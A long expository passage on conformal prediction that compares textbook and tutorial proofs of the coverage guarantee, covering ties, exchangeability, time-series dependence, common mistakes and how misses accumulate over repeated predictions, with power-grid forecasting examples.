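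So ties never push coverage below the target, but they can push it far above. Suppose a power grid has either no outage or one outage in each hour, independently and with equal probability, and the forecast is always zero. Every score is then 0 or 1. With ten calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.2$, the conformal quantile is the ninth smallest score. It equals 0 only if at least nine of the ten scores are 0, which has probability 11/1,024. The interval misses only if the quantile is 0 and the new score is 1, so coverage is 99.5%, compared with 81.8% without ties.

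Angelopoulos and colleagues give two limits on the excess. Their theorem adds to $k/(n+1)$ the probability that the new score equals at least one of the old ones. An exercise gives a limit that can be much tighter, $1-\alpha$ plus the expected share of the $n+1$ scores that equal $T$. This second limit holds because fewer than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ scores lie strictly below $T$, so the number at or below $T$ is less than $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ plus the number equal to $T$. If every score occurs exactly twice, the first limit is above 100%, while the second is $1-\alpha+2/(n+1)$. Without ties, exactly one score equals $T$, and the second limit becomes the upper bound of the theorem.

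For continuous measurements such as demand in megawatts, ties are rare enough to ignore unless the data are coarsely rounded. Users who need exact coverage with tied scores can use a randomized version of the method, which breaks ties when it builds the prediction set.

### What the proof does not need

None of the four steps requires accurate forecasts. A model that predicts zero every hour has the same coverage guarantee as the best available model, but its errors make its intervals wide.

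The proof does not use the distribution of the scores either. *Who Wins Where?* stresses that the score needs no regularity, continuity or boundedness, and that the shape of its distribution affects only how useful the results are. Fisher's 1935 rule for normal data works because a ratio built from the next draw, the sample average and the sample standard deviation has the same t-distribution whatever the true mean and variance. Statisticians call such a quantity a pivot. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) describes the rank of the new score as the pivot of conformal prediction. The rank is a pivot for all exchangeable data without ties.

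The guarantee also holds for very small samples. With a single calibration score and $\alpha = 0.5$, $k$ is 1, and the next score is at most the first one with probability exactly 1/2. A larger $n$ only narrows the gap between the two bounds, whereas many other results in statistics hold only approximately and improve as $n$ grows.

The theorem does not require independence either, which is useful in the thermometer example. With $Z$ held fixed, the errors are still exchangeable, so the theorem applies for each value of $Z$ separately. A day with a large offset has wider intervals than a day with a small one, but the same 9/11 coverage.

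Vovk reports a result by Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman that the stronger assumption of independent draws from one distribution allows only limited improvement, because any prediction method valid for such draws can be turned into a conformal one with little loss. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) rederives a known theorem that any prediction set with the guaranteed coverage for all exchangeable distributions must have the conformal form for some score function. The split recipe is a special case in which the score function comes from separate data.

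### From exchangeable data to exchangeable scores

The theorem assumes exchangeable scores, while users usually think about whether the data are exchangeable. If the model was fitted on separate data, exchangeable observations give exchangeable scores. The fitted model computes each score from an observation and its inputs, using the same formula every time, so reordering the observations with their inputs reorders the scores in the same way. If that reordering leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, it also leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged.

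The fitted model is random because it depends on the training data. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the exact requirement, that the calibration data and the next observation be exchangeable once the training data are held fixed. This holds if they are exchangeable and independent of the training data, or if the whole record, including the training data, is exchangeable. In either case the scores are generally dependent, since a badly fitted model raises all of them together. The model corresponds to the shared offset $Z$, and Kuchibhotla shows that the offset example extends to any function $W_i = f(X_i, Z)$.

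Kuchibhotla also discusses a criterion due to Dean and Verducci, under which a calculation preserves exchangeability if every reordering of its outputs can be produced by reordering its inputs. Suppose the forecast is an average, the data are ten independent values with variance 1, and we want to predict the tenth.

- If the average comes from the first nine values, the first nine residuals each have variance $1 - 1/9 = 0.89$, while the tenth has variance $1 + 1/9 = 1.11$. The residuals do not even have the same distribution, so they are not exchangeable. This is the exchangeability version of the warning against training residuals.
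- If the average comes from nine other values, all ten residuals have variance 1.11 and are exchangeable. This is the split recipe.
- If the average includes all ten values, every residual has variance 0.9, and the residuals are again exchangeable. But the user would need to know the tenth value in advance. The original version of conformal prediction gets around this by trying every candidate for it.

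With time series, exchangeable data are usually too much to hope for. But the proof needs only exchangeable scores, and a good forecaster can produce these from a series that is far from exchangeable. Consider a first-order autoregression,

$$Y_t = \varphi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where the $\varepsilon_t$ are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0, and $\varphi$ is a number between −1 and 1. Each value is a fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise. In the stationary version of this series, the correlation between two values $h$ steps apart is $\varphi^h$, since every further step multiplies it by $\varphi$. With $\varphi = 0.8$, neighbors have correlation 0.8 and values two steps apart have 0.64. As with the moving-average errors, the correlation depends on the gap, so reordering changes the joint distribution and the series is not exchangeable.

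Now let the point forecast be $\varphi Y_{t-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the true coefficient. The residual is then $\varepsilon_t$, so the residuals are independent, their absolute values are exchangeable, and the theorem applies in full, even though the data violate its usual assumption.

This depends on having the right coefficient. In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series* (2022), an appendix works out what happens with an estimate $\hat\varphi$ that differs from $\varphi$. The residual becomes

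$$Y_t - \hat\varphi Y_{t-1} = (\varphi - \hat\varphi) Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

so it still contains a piece of the previous value, and neighboring residuals share information. For $\varphi = 0.8$ and noise with variance 1, the consequences are as follows.

| Coefficient in the forecast | Variance of the residuals | Correlation one step apart | Correlation two steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 (true) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
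| 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 0 (constant forecast) | 2.78 | 0.800 | 0.640 |

A small estimation error leaves the residuals slightly correlated, while a model that ignores the dependence leaves all of it in the residuals. The same appendix gives an example with outside inputs where a misspecified model produces autoregressive residuals even though the noise is independent. Omitting temperature from a load forecast would have a similar effect, because warm hours tend to follow warm hours.

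The coverage guarantee holds for any forecaster when the data are exchangeable. For a dependent series, the guarantee is exact only if the forecaster removes whatever makes the order of the scores matter, and in practice no fitted model does that perfectly.

Correlations between residuals can also be a misleading check of exchangeability, because the usual interval depends on absolute residuals. If calm spells alternate with volatile ones, the residuals can be uncorrelated while their sizes are strongly related, so the absolute residuals are not exchangeable. Residuals whose signs strictly alternate are not exchangeable, but their absolute values are if they are independent draws from one distribution. In that case, the coverage guarantee holds for an interval built from absolute residuals but not for one built from signed residuals.

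### How coverage fails without the symmetry

If the scores are not exchangeable, some ranks can be more likely than others for the new score. Three values from the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.8$ are enough to show this. Suppose the noise is normal, the forecast is a constant, and the score is the signed residual, as suits a user who needs only an upper limit. With two calibration scores and $\alpha = 1/3$, $k$ is 2, so the interval misses when the third score is the largest of the three. This would have probability 1/3 if the scores were exchangeable.

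For normal variables there is a formula for the probability that $Y_3$ exceeds both of the others:

$$\frac14 + \frac{\arcsin r}{2\pi},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between $Y_3 - Y_1$ and $Y_3 - Y_2$. Here $r$ is 0.671, which gives 36.7%. By symmetry in time the first value is also the largest with probability 36.7%, and the middle one has the remaining 26.6%. The middle value has two close neighbors, and it is harder to exceed two values that tend to move along with it than one. The new score always comes at an end, so it takes the top rank too often, and coverage is 63.3% instead of 66.7%. That is a modest loss for a correlation of 0.8, and in simulations by Barber and Pananjady the loss from short-range dependence shrinks as the calibration set grows.

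Larger calibration sets do not always help. Suppose someone replaces the thermometer right after the last calibration hour, and the new one has its own random offset, drawn from the same distribution as the old one. Each error still has the same distribution as before, but the new error is uncorrelated with the old ones, which still have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. If the offsets are much larger than the other sources of error, all the calibration scores are close to the size of the old offset, and the new score is close to the size of the new offset. Either offset is equally likely to be the larger, so coverage is about 50%, regardless of the number of calibration scores or the target coverage level, as long as the interval is finite.

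Suppose a forecaster goes steadily out of date because of drift, and its scores rise at every step. Each new score is then larger than every old one, so it has rank $n+1$ and exceeds $\hat q$ for every $k$ up to $n$. Any finite interval therefore has a coverage probability of zero, however many calibration scores there are. If the scores fall at every step instead, coverage is 100% and the intervals are wider than necessary.

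A user can look for such patterns with a permutation test, which Angelopoulos and colleagues present as a test of exchangeability. The user picks a statistic that would be large if exchangeability failed in a particular way, then computes it for every ordering of the record, including the original. The p-value is the share of orderings for which the statistic is at least as large as it is for the original. Under exchangeability, the p-value is 0.05 or less with probability at most 5%.

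The ten example scores arrived in the order 2, 5, 1, 4, 8, 3, 6, 12, 7, 9. The first five average 4 and the last five average 7.4, a rise that would be unremarkable in exchangeable scores. Of the 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five, 36 give averages at least 3.4 apart, so the p-value is 0.14. If the scores had risen from 1 to 10 in steps of 1, only 2 of the 252 divisions would give a gap as large as the observed one, for a p-value of 0.008. Comparing halves is a poor way to detect dependence between neighboring scores, which a statistic such as the correlation between successive scores detects better.

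## How tutorials and textbooks prove the same result

Besides the rank proof, tutorials and textbooks prove the coverage guarantee by treating the next value as a draw from an unordered collection, by inverting a hypothesis test, or by adding an infinite score to the calibration list. All of these proofs rely on the same symmetry but use it at different points, which affects how easily a reader can adapt them to non-exchangeable data. Most of the texts start from full conformal prediction, the original version of the method, and present the split recipe as a special case.

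### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction uses every observation both to fit the model and to set the width of the interval. A model fitted to the $n$ past values usually has smaller errors on them than on the next value. If the next value were also part of the fit, its error would be comparable with the others. Nobody knows that value yet, so the user tries every possible one. For each candidate value $y$, Angelopoulos and colleagues give these steps:

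1. Add $y$ to the record as if it were the next observation.
2. Fit the model to all $n+1$ values.
3. Compute all $n+1$ scores from this fit.
4. Keep $y$ if its score is at most the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$ scores, with the same $k$ as in the split recipe.

The prediction set consists of all the candidates that the user keeps.

Coverage depends only on the case where the candidate equals the true value. The list then holds $n+1$ exchangeable observations, and every score comes from one model fitted to all of them. If the fit does not depend on the order of the list, the scores are exchangeable too, and the rank proof applies. The fits with wrong candidates affect the size of the prediction set but not its coverage.

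Shafer and Vovk try the method on the 19 counts from Czuber's urn, which add up to 314. Their score is the distance from the average of all 20 numbers, including the candidate $z$. That average is $(314 + z)/20$. For 95% coverage, $k$ is 19, so $z$ stays if its distance is at most the largest of the other 19. The extreme counts are 10 and 22, so after multiplying by 20 the condition is

$$|314 - 19z| \le \max\{|314 + z - 440|,\ |314 + z - 200|\}.$$

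This holds for $z$ between 10 and 214/9, or about 23.8. The whole numbers in that range are 10 to 23, the same as with Fisher's rule, but this calculation does not require a normal distribution. The split recipe could not give a finite 95% interval here because it would need all 19 counts for calibration, leaving none for estimating the average.

Linear regression also allows an exact calculation. Shafer and Vovk predict the petal width of an iris from its sepal length, using 24 other irises. When the candidate $y$ is included in the fit, every absolute residual has the form $|c_i y + d_i|$ with known $c_i$ and $d_i$. Each of the 24 flowers therefore gives a range of $y$ in which its absolute residual is at least as large as the new flower's. The 96% prediction set, 1.0 to 2.4, contains every $y$ in at least one of these ranges. The 92% set, 1.0 to 2.3, contains every $y$ in at least two.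 The standard formulas for normal errors give 1.0 to 2.3 at 96% and 1.1 to 2.2 at 92%. The actual width was 1.4.

Most other models have no such shortcut, so the user has to refit the model for each point on a grid of candidates. A forecaster who issues an interval every hour would have to repeat all of these refits every hour.

If the user fitted the scoring model earlier on separate data, adding a candidate to the record no longer changes the model, so the other $n$ scores are the same for every candidate. Sorting the scores once is then enough to determine which candidates to keep. This is the split recipe.

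### The bag of tiles

Shafer and Vovk wrote their 2008 tutorial for readers who know prediction methods such as nearest neighbors and support-vector machines and want to attach confidence levels to the predictions. In their backward-looking definition of exchangeability, Joe writes the values he has observed on tiles, shakes them in a bag and hands the bag to Bill, who can see the values but not their order. The values are exchangeable if, given the bag, every order is as likely as it would be if someone drew the tiles at random without replacement. If the tiles are 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, the last value was a 4 with probability 2/5, and each of the 30 distinct orders has probability 1/30.

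The proof of coverage has three steps.

1. Suppose that the next value is $z$. The bag then holds the old values and $z$, and each tile is equally likely to have come last.
2. Compute the p-value of $z$, which is the share of tiles whose score is at least as large as that of $z$. Reject $z$ if the p-value is $\alpha$ or less.
3. In any bag, at most a share $\alpha$ of the tiles have a p-value that small. The true value is therefore rejected with probability at most $\alpha$.

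Of the ten example scores, only 12 is above a new score of 10. Counting the new score itself gives a p-value of 2/11, or 0.18, which is below $\alpha = 0.2$, so the user rejects the score. A new score of 8.5 has a p-value of 3/11, or 0.27, so the user keeps it. The conformal quantile of 9 leads to the same decisions.

Ties need no special treatment, because a bag can hold several copies of a value, but they again push coverage above the target. Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 random samples of 25 irises and predicted the species of one flower in each, with a target of 92%. Prediction sets from a score based on the average of each species contained the true species 918 times. Scores based on nearest neighbors and on a support-vector machine produced ties more often, and their sets contained it 959 and 957 times.

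One of the irises also shows why the confidence level is not the probability that a particular prediction is correct. With the nearest-neighbor score and a confidence level of two thirds, the prediction set for that flower was empty, so it was certain to be wrong. Shafer and Vovk follow the statistician Jerzy Neyman in treating the confidence level as a probability in the full sense only before the data arrive, and as a description of the method instead of any single interval.

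The bag argument also proves that no rule can do much better than conformal prediction if it ignores the order of the old data, guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data and gives larger sets at higher confidence levels. When the data are certain to be some ordering of one particular bag, the coverage guarantee limits the share of values in the bag that such a rule can reject to $\alpha$. If each value's score is the highest confidence level at which the rule would still reject it, the conformal sets built from this score always lie inside the rule's own sets.

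The approach also works with summaries of the past other than the bag. If the summary keeps only the number of values, their average and their sum of squares, and every list with that summary is equally likely, conformal prediction reproduces Fisher's interval exactly. Another summary keeps a separate bag for each category. In a collection of 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, the ordinary 95% method was wrong on far more than 5% of the 5s, and keeping a separate bag for each digit brought that rate back to about 5%. A load forecaster can keep one bag for each hour of the day, as one of the methods for New York does. Errors at 3:00 then need to be exchangeable only with errors at 3:00 on other days.

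The postal images also illustrate a failure of exchangeability. Shafer and Vovk predicted them one after another, once in random order and once in the original order. In random order, the 95% method had an error rate of about 5% throughout. In the original order, its error rate was 5% on the first 7,291 images and 8% on the last 2,007, which differ systematically from the earlier ones. Random order makes the data exchangeable by construction, so the comparison isolates the effect of the order. A forecaster can run the same comparison on a record of past scores.

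Shafer and Vovk leave some technical points about conditional probability to the book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, which gives the fully rigorous argument. They also use the backward view to prove that successive errors are independent under exchangeability, a result discussed in the next section.

### Inverting a permutation test

Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote *Theoretical Foundations* for people who develop statistical methods, at about the level of a first-year graduate course. Cambridge University Press is to publish the book, and a free 2026 pre-publication copy is available. The book proves the coverage theorem in several ways. One proof treats each candidate value as a hypothesis and checks it with a permutation test.

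The p-value of the test in the previous section is the share of orderings whose statistic is at least as large as that of the original order. The proof that the test works has two steps.

1. Fix a list of values and compute the p-value of every ordering. Among the orderings with a p-value of $\alpha$ or less, pick the one with the smallest statistic. By the definition of the p-value, at most a share $\alpha$ of all orderings have a statistic at least that large. These include every ordering with a p-value of $\alpha$ or less, so at most a share $\alpha$ of orderings have such a p-value.
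2. If the data are exchangeable, shuffling them at random does not change their distribution. The p-value of the actual record therefore behaves like that of a randomly chosen ordering, and it is $\alpha$ or less with probability at most $\alpha$.

Conformal prediction uses the score of the last value as the test statistic. Eleven values have 39,916,800 orderings, but the statistic depends only on which value comes last, and each value comes last in 3,628,800 of them. The share of orderings that gives the p-value is therefore a share of the eleven values, and the p-value is the same as in the bag proof. The prediction set contains every candidate that the test does not reject, a construction statisticians call inverting a test.

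This approach connects conformal prediction to a large literature on permutation tests. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite, for example, a 1989 paper by Besag and Clifford that extends such tests to data generated by Markov chains, in which each value depends on the past only through the value before it. The approach also makes clear that the test is of whether the whole record, completed with the candidate, is exchangeable. If the old errors already drift, that hypothesis is false for every candidate, including the true value, and the theorem no longer limits how often the user rejects that value.

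### Drawing from the empirical distribution

The empirical distribution of a list of $n+1$ values gives each entry probability $1/(n+1)$, so a value that occurs twice gets $2/(n+1)$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the data are exchangeable, then given their empirical distribution, each observation is a draw from that distribution. The empirical distribution does not depend on the order of the data, so the observations are still exchangeable given that distribution. For any given set, the observations therefore all have the same chance of lying in it. These chances must average to the share of the list in that set, so each one equals that share.

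Coverage follows because the next score is a draw from the list of all $n+1$ scores. By the definition of a quantile, it is at most the list's $(1-\alpha)$-quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is the bag argument stated in terms of distributions. It handles ties without extra work, and the observations can be images or vectors as well as numbers.

Another proof in the book treats split conformal prediction as a way of tuning an error rate. Let $\lambda^*$ be the smallest threshold that at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ scores exceed. Because $\lambda^*$ depends on the next score, the user can't compute it in advance and instead computes $\hat q$ by counting the next score as a miss regardless of its value. This means $\hat q$ is never below $\lambda^*$. By exchangeability, every score has the same probability of exceeding $\lambda^*$. That probability equals the expected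 share of scores above $\lambda^*$, which is at most $\alpha$, so the next score exceeds $\hat q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. If the next score in the worked example is 8.5, then $\lambda^*$ is 8.5 and $\hat q$ is 9.

Because this proof works with an average error, it extends to errors other than misses. A grid operator who cares about the size of a shortfall rather than its frequency could choose the upper limit so that the expected shortfall, capped at some maximum, stays below a chosen level.

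### Adding an infinite score

The shortest proofs use order statistics. In *A Gentle Introduction*, written for practitioners, Angelopoulos and Bates assume that no two scores are equal and sort the calibration scores. By exchangeability, the next score is at most the $k$-th smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, and substituting the value of $k$ gives the coverage guarantee. The score is easy to change because the proof depends only on ranks. The proof is less informative for readers working with time series, because the assumption appears only in the phrase "by exchangeability".

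*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) adds a score of plus infinity to the $n$ calibration scores and takes the ordinary $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of the longer list, instead of correcting the rank. In the worked example, the list is 1 to 9, 12 and infinity, and $0.8 \times 11 = 8.8$ rounds up to the ninth entry, which is 9. When the calibration set is too small to give a finite quantile, the quantile is the infinite entry, so no separate rule is needed.

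The infinite score is a placeholder for the next score, which has not been observed yet. The proof of the quantile lemma uses the fact that raising a list entry that is already above the quantile does not change the quantile. So if the next score is above the quantile of the complete list, replacing it with infinity leaves that quantile unchanged. The next score is therefore above the quantile of the complete list exactly when it is above the quantile of the list with infinity in its place. Because the complete list contains the next score, the rank argument applies to it and completes the proof. As before, only the upper bound on coverage requires distinct scores or random tie-breaking.

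Tibshirani and colleagues then give a second, longer proof that conditions on the unordered scores, as in the bag argument. They do this because the proof uses exchangeability in only one step, to show that the next score equals each of the $n+1$ values with probability $1/(n+1)$. If the correct probabilities are different and the user knows them, the user can substitute them for the equal ones, and the rest of the proof still holds. The result is a weighted quantile, in which some past scores count for more than others.

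The main application in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* is to data where the model's inputs have a new distribution but the outcome depends on them as before. The paper tests the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with test inputs deliberately shifted and a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary split intervals covered 82.2% of the values on average, and intervals weighted with the true likelihood ratio covered 90.8%. Weighting removes the theoretical upper bound on coverage, so coverage can be far above the target if one score has much of the total weight.

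### One theorem for several methods

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, turn the conditioning argument into a general recipe for researchers who want to extend the method. The user specifies three things:

- some partial information about the data, which must at least reveal the bag,
- a score for the last value,
- a probability distribution for the order of the data given the partial information.

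The p-value is the probability, given partial information about the data, of a score at least as large as the observed one. In full conformal prediction, the partial information is the bag of data values without their order, and all orders are equally likely. In split conformal prediction, the partial information also includes the training data in their original order, so only the calibration data and the next value are shuffled. The guarantee therefore holds for each fixed training set, not only on average over training sets.

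The distribution that the user specifies may be wrong. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the data and the partial information, and let $Q$ be a distribution that agrees with the user's assumptions. Then

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \alpha + d_{TV}(P, Q),$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. The proof is short. Under $Q$ the user's probabilities are correct, so a miss has probability at most $\alpha$. Its probability under $P$ can be larger by at most the total variation distance.

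For example, suppose three successive values of the autoregression with $\varphi = 0.8$ and standard normal noise are 0, 1 and 3 in some order. The likelihood of an order depends only on which value is in the middle. That value is 1 with probability 83%, because this gives a smoother path. It is 0 with probability 10% and 3 with probability 6%. The last value is therefore 0 with probability 45%, 1 with probability 8% and 3 with probability 47%, instead of the one third each that exchangeability would give.

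Once the bag is known, a miss depends only on which value comes last. For this bag, treating the values as equally likely to come last misstates the probability of any such event by at most 25 percentage points, and the largest error is in the probability that the last value is 1. With the signed score from the previous section and $\alpha = 1/3$, the interval misses when the last value is the largest. This happens with probability 47% instead of 33%, an error within the 25-point limit. Other bags have lower miss probabilities, and the average over all bags is the 36.7% from the previous section. A user who knew $\varphi$ could use the correct probabilities and avoid the loss of coverage.

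Nobody knows the exact distribution of the orders, so the size of the distance matters. Barber and Tibshirani recover an existing bound that holds for data with any joint distribution, however dependent. The loss in that bound is small if swapping the newest score with an older one barely changes the distribution of the scores. The sections on dependence and drift show how large the loss can be.

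### Where the accounts differ

| Account | Written for | Main proof | Ties | What it extends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafer and Vovk | Machine-learning readers | Bag of tiles | Allowed, with higher coverage | Other summaries of the past |
| Angelopoulos and Bates | Practitioners | Order statistics | Assumed absent | Other scores |
| Tibshirani and colleagues | Researchers | Infinite score | Allowed for the lower bound | Weighted scores |
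| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Graduate students and researchers | Four proofs, including the permutation test | Allowed, with a limit on the excess | Other tests and other kinds of error |
| Barber and Tibshirani | Researchers | Distribution of the order given partial information | Allowed | Approximately known distributions |

Some texts state the theorem for independent draws from one distribution and others for exchangeable data. Angelopoulos and colleagues state it for independent draws in their introduction and later weaken the assumption. They return to independent draws for calibration-conditional coverage, where the stronger assumption matters. If someone draws all eleven tiles from a bag without replacement, the draws are exchangeable, and an interval built from the first ten with $\alpha = 0.2$ has a marginal coverage of 9/11. But the first ten tiles determine the eleventh, so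 the coverage given those ten is either 0 or 1.

The accounts also differ on whether coverage is exact. The bag proof gives only a lower bound on coverage, which is all a user needs for safety. Tibshirani and colleagues credit the later upper bound to the 2018 article by Lei and colleagues. This upper bound shows that the interval is not much wider than the forecaster's errors require.

The equivalent formulas are easy to mix up. The level $(1-\alpha)(1+1/n)$ applies to the list of $n$ scores, and the level $1-\alpha$ applies to the list that also includes the infinite score. Using the higher level on the longer list makes the finite-sample correction twice. In the worked example this gives $0.88 \times 11 = 9.68$, so the quantile is the tenth entry, 12, instead of 9. Using the lower level on the shorter list gives the plain quantile, which has a coverage of 72.7% in the example.

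A related mistake is to leave the new score out of its own p-value. If the new score is larger than all ten calibration scores, the correct p-value is 1/11, but leaving out the new score gives 0, so the user would reject that value at every error level. At $\alpha = 0.01$, this mistake produces a finite interval with 90.9% coverage (10/11) instead of 99%. Permutation tests that use a random sample of orderings have the same problem if the user does not count the original order. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a 2010 paper by Phipson and Smyth, who found that this omission can cause extreme violations of the error rate.

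The most important mistake for time series is using full conformal prediction with a model whose fit depends on the order of the data. Suppose there are 20 values, including the candidate, and the model memorizes the oldest nine and ignores the rest. Those nine have scores of zero, and the other eleven scores are exchangeable. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the candidate stays in the prediction set if its score is among the 18 smallest, which means among the nine smallest of the eleven. Even for independent data, coverage is 9/11, or 81.8%, instead of 90%. A model that gives the most weight to recent values tends to make the prediction set wider than necessary, because the candidate pulls the fit toward itself more than any other value does and so tends to get too small a score.

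Shafer and Vovk mention that some implementations of support-vector machines also depend on the order of the examples, and that shuffling them before the fit solves the problem. Shuffling works poorly for forecasters that rely on order, such as exponential smoothing. The split recipe avoids this problem because Barber and Tibshirani's version of the theorem allows any use of order within the training data. A forecaster can therefore weight recent training values as heavily as needed.

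## Repeating the prediction along an exchangeable stream

The coverage theorem applies to one interval for one new value. A grid operator who issues an interval every hour also needs to know how the misses accumulate. Even with exchangeable scores, that depends on whether the operator ignores each new score, adds it to the calibration set, replaces the oldest score with it, or refits the model with the new observation included.

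### One calibration set for every prediction

Computing $\hat q$ once and using it for all later intervals takes the least computation. Each interval then has the guaranteed marginal coverage, but the misses are correlated because the intervals share one quantile.

In the worked example with ten calibration scores, the first new score is a hit with probability 9/11, or 82%. Suppose it misses. The eleven scores now divide the number line into twelve gaps, and the next score is equally likely to land in any of them. Nine gaps lie below $\hat q$, so the chance of a hit falls to 9/12, or 75%. If the first score had been a hit, it would have split one of the lower gaps in two, and the chance would have risen to 10/12, or 83%. After $m$ predictions with $h$ hits, the chance that the next one is a hit is

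$$\frac{k+h}{n+m+1}.$$

This is Pólya's urn again, starting with $k$ red balls for hits and $n+1-k$ black balls for misses. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) uses this rule to derive the exact distribution of the number of hits in any future batch. Without ties, the distribution depends only on $n$, $\alpha$ and the size of the batch.

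When every prediction uses the same quantile from $n$ calibration scores, the correlation between any two misses is $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.01 for 100 scores. Because every pair of predictions has this correlation, its effect on realized coverage does not average out. Over a year of hourly predictions with 100 scores and a 90% target, realized coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points if misses were independent.

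### The Beta law

The spread has a simple formula when the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a score is at most $x$. Given the calibration scores, the next score is a hit with probability $F(S_{(k)})$, the calibration-conditional coverage. The values $U_i = F(S_i)$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and applying $F$ keeps the scores in the same order. The calibration-conditional coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers.

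For that number to be close to $u$, one of the $n$ values must be close to $u$, $k-1$ must be below it and $n-k$ above it. Counting the ways to assign these roles gives the density

$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\; u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k}.$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean is $p = k/(n+1)$, the marginal coverage from the rank proof, and its variance is $p(1-p)/(n+2)$. For a 90% target:

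| Calibration scores | Rank $k$ | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution. The distribution's lower tail gives the chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to low coverage. With 100 scores, 45% of calibration sets give a coverage below 90%. A user who finds that too risky can choose a higher rank, and Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to lower $\alpha$ until the chance of falling short is acceptably small. Using the 95th smallest of the 100 scores instead of the 91st reduces that chance from 45% to 6%, but widens the intervals.

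Marques F. also tabulates how many scores a user needs to keep long-run coverage close to the target. For a 90% target, 128 scores are enough to keep coverage within 5 percentage points with probability 95%. Keeping it within 1 point takes 3,448 scores, or nearly five months of hourly data, and keeping it within half a point takes 13,821.

Exchangeability alone does not imply the Beta law for calibration-conditional coverage. The urn rule uses only the order of the scores, so the number of hits in a batch has the same distribution for all exchangeable scores without ties. The chance of a hit given the calibration scores also depends on their values. For the eleven tiles drawn from one bag, this chance is either 0 or 1, and its standard deviation is 39 percentage points, whereas the Beta law would give 11. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the quantiles of the calibration scores must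 settle near the true quantiles, which exchangeability does not ensure.

The Beta law for the long-run share of hits still holds for an infinite exchangeable stream. By de Finetti's theorem, the scores are independent given their common distribution, and the Beta law is the same for every continuous distribution. The load forecaster with the badly calibrated thermometer therefore has the same chance of an unlucky calibration set as one with independent errors.

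### Adding each score to the calibration set

If the model stays fixed but each new score joins the calibration set, the interval for hour 500 uses 499 scores and the next one uses 500. The misses are independent, even though successive intervals share almost all their data.

A small case shows why. Three distinct scores can arrive in six orders, which are equally likely under exchangeability. For each order, note the rank of the second score among the first two and the rank of the third among all three:

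| Order of arrival | Rank of the second among two | Rank of the third among three |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each combination of the second and third scores' ranks on arrival occurs in exactly one order of the three scores. Knowing that the second score was larger than the first therefore doesn't change the probabilities for the third score's rank. The same holds for any number of scores, because $t$ scores have $1 \times 2 \times \cdots \times t$ orders and the same number of combinations of ranks on arrival. Whether an interval misses depends only on the new score's rank on arrival, so the misses are independent.

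Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result more generally, for full conformal prediction with a model that is refitted symmetrically at every step. In their argument, once the contents of the bag of tiles at time $t$ are known, the p-value at time $t$ depends only on which tile came last. Later p-values depend on the bag but not on the order in which its tiles arrived, so they carry no information about the p-value at time $t$.

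They credit the result to a 2002 paper by Vovk. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, states it for smoothed p-values, which break ties at random:

$$p_t = \frac{\#\{i \le t: S_i > S_t\} + \theta_t\, \#\{i \le t: S_i = S_t\}}{t},$$

where # counts the scores that satisfy the condition and $\theta_t$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, the smoothed p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with or without ties. In the worked example, a new score of 8.5 has two of the ten old scores above it, so its p-value is a random point between 2/11 and 3/11. It is at most 0.2 one time in five. A user who rejects a value when its smoothed p-value is at most $\alpha$ has a miss rate of exactly $\alpha$, instead of the 2/11 that the ordinary recipe gives here.

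Because the misses are independent, realized coverage converges to the target by the law of large numbers. Without smoothing, if there are no ties, the chance of a miss at step $t$ lies between $\alpha - 1/t$ and $\alpha$, so the limit is the same. With ties, long-run coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. Over a year of hourly predictions, realized coverage typically deviates from the target by 0.3 percentage points, as expected for independent trials.

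If $\hat q$ is too small, it tends to stay too small for a while, which makes one miss more likely to follow another. But each miss also adds a large score to the calibration set, which tends to raise $\hat q$, and here the two effects cancel. With a fixed calibration set, only the first effect is present.

Shafer and Vovk found the same independence in Fisher's 1935 intervals and in the standard prediction intervals for linear regression, when a forecaster applies them to a growing record. They say nobody had noticed it for linear regression before their work.

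### Betting against exchangeability

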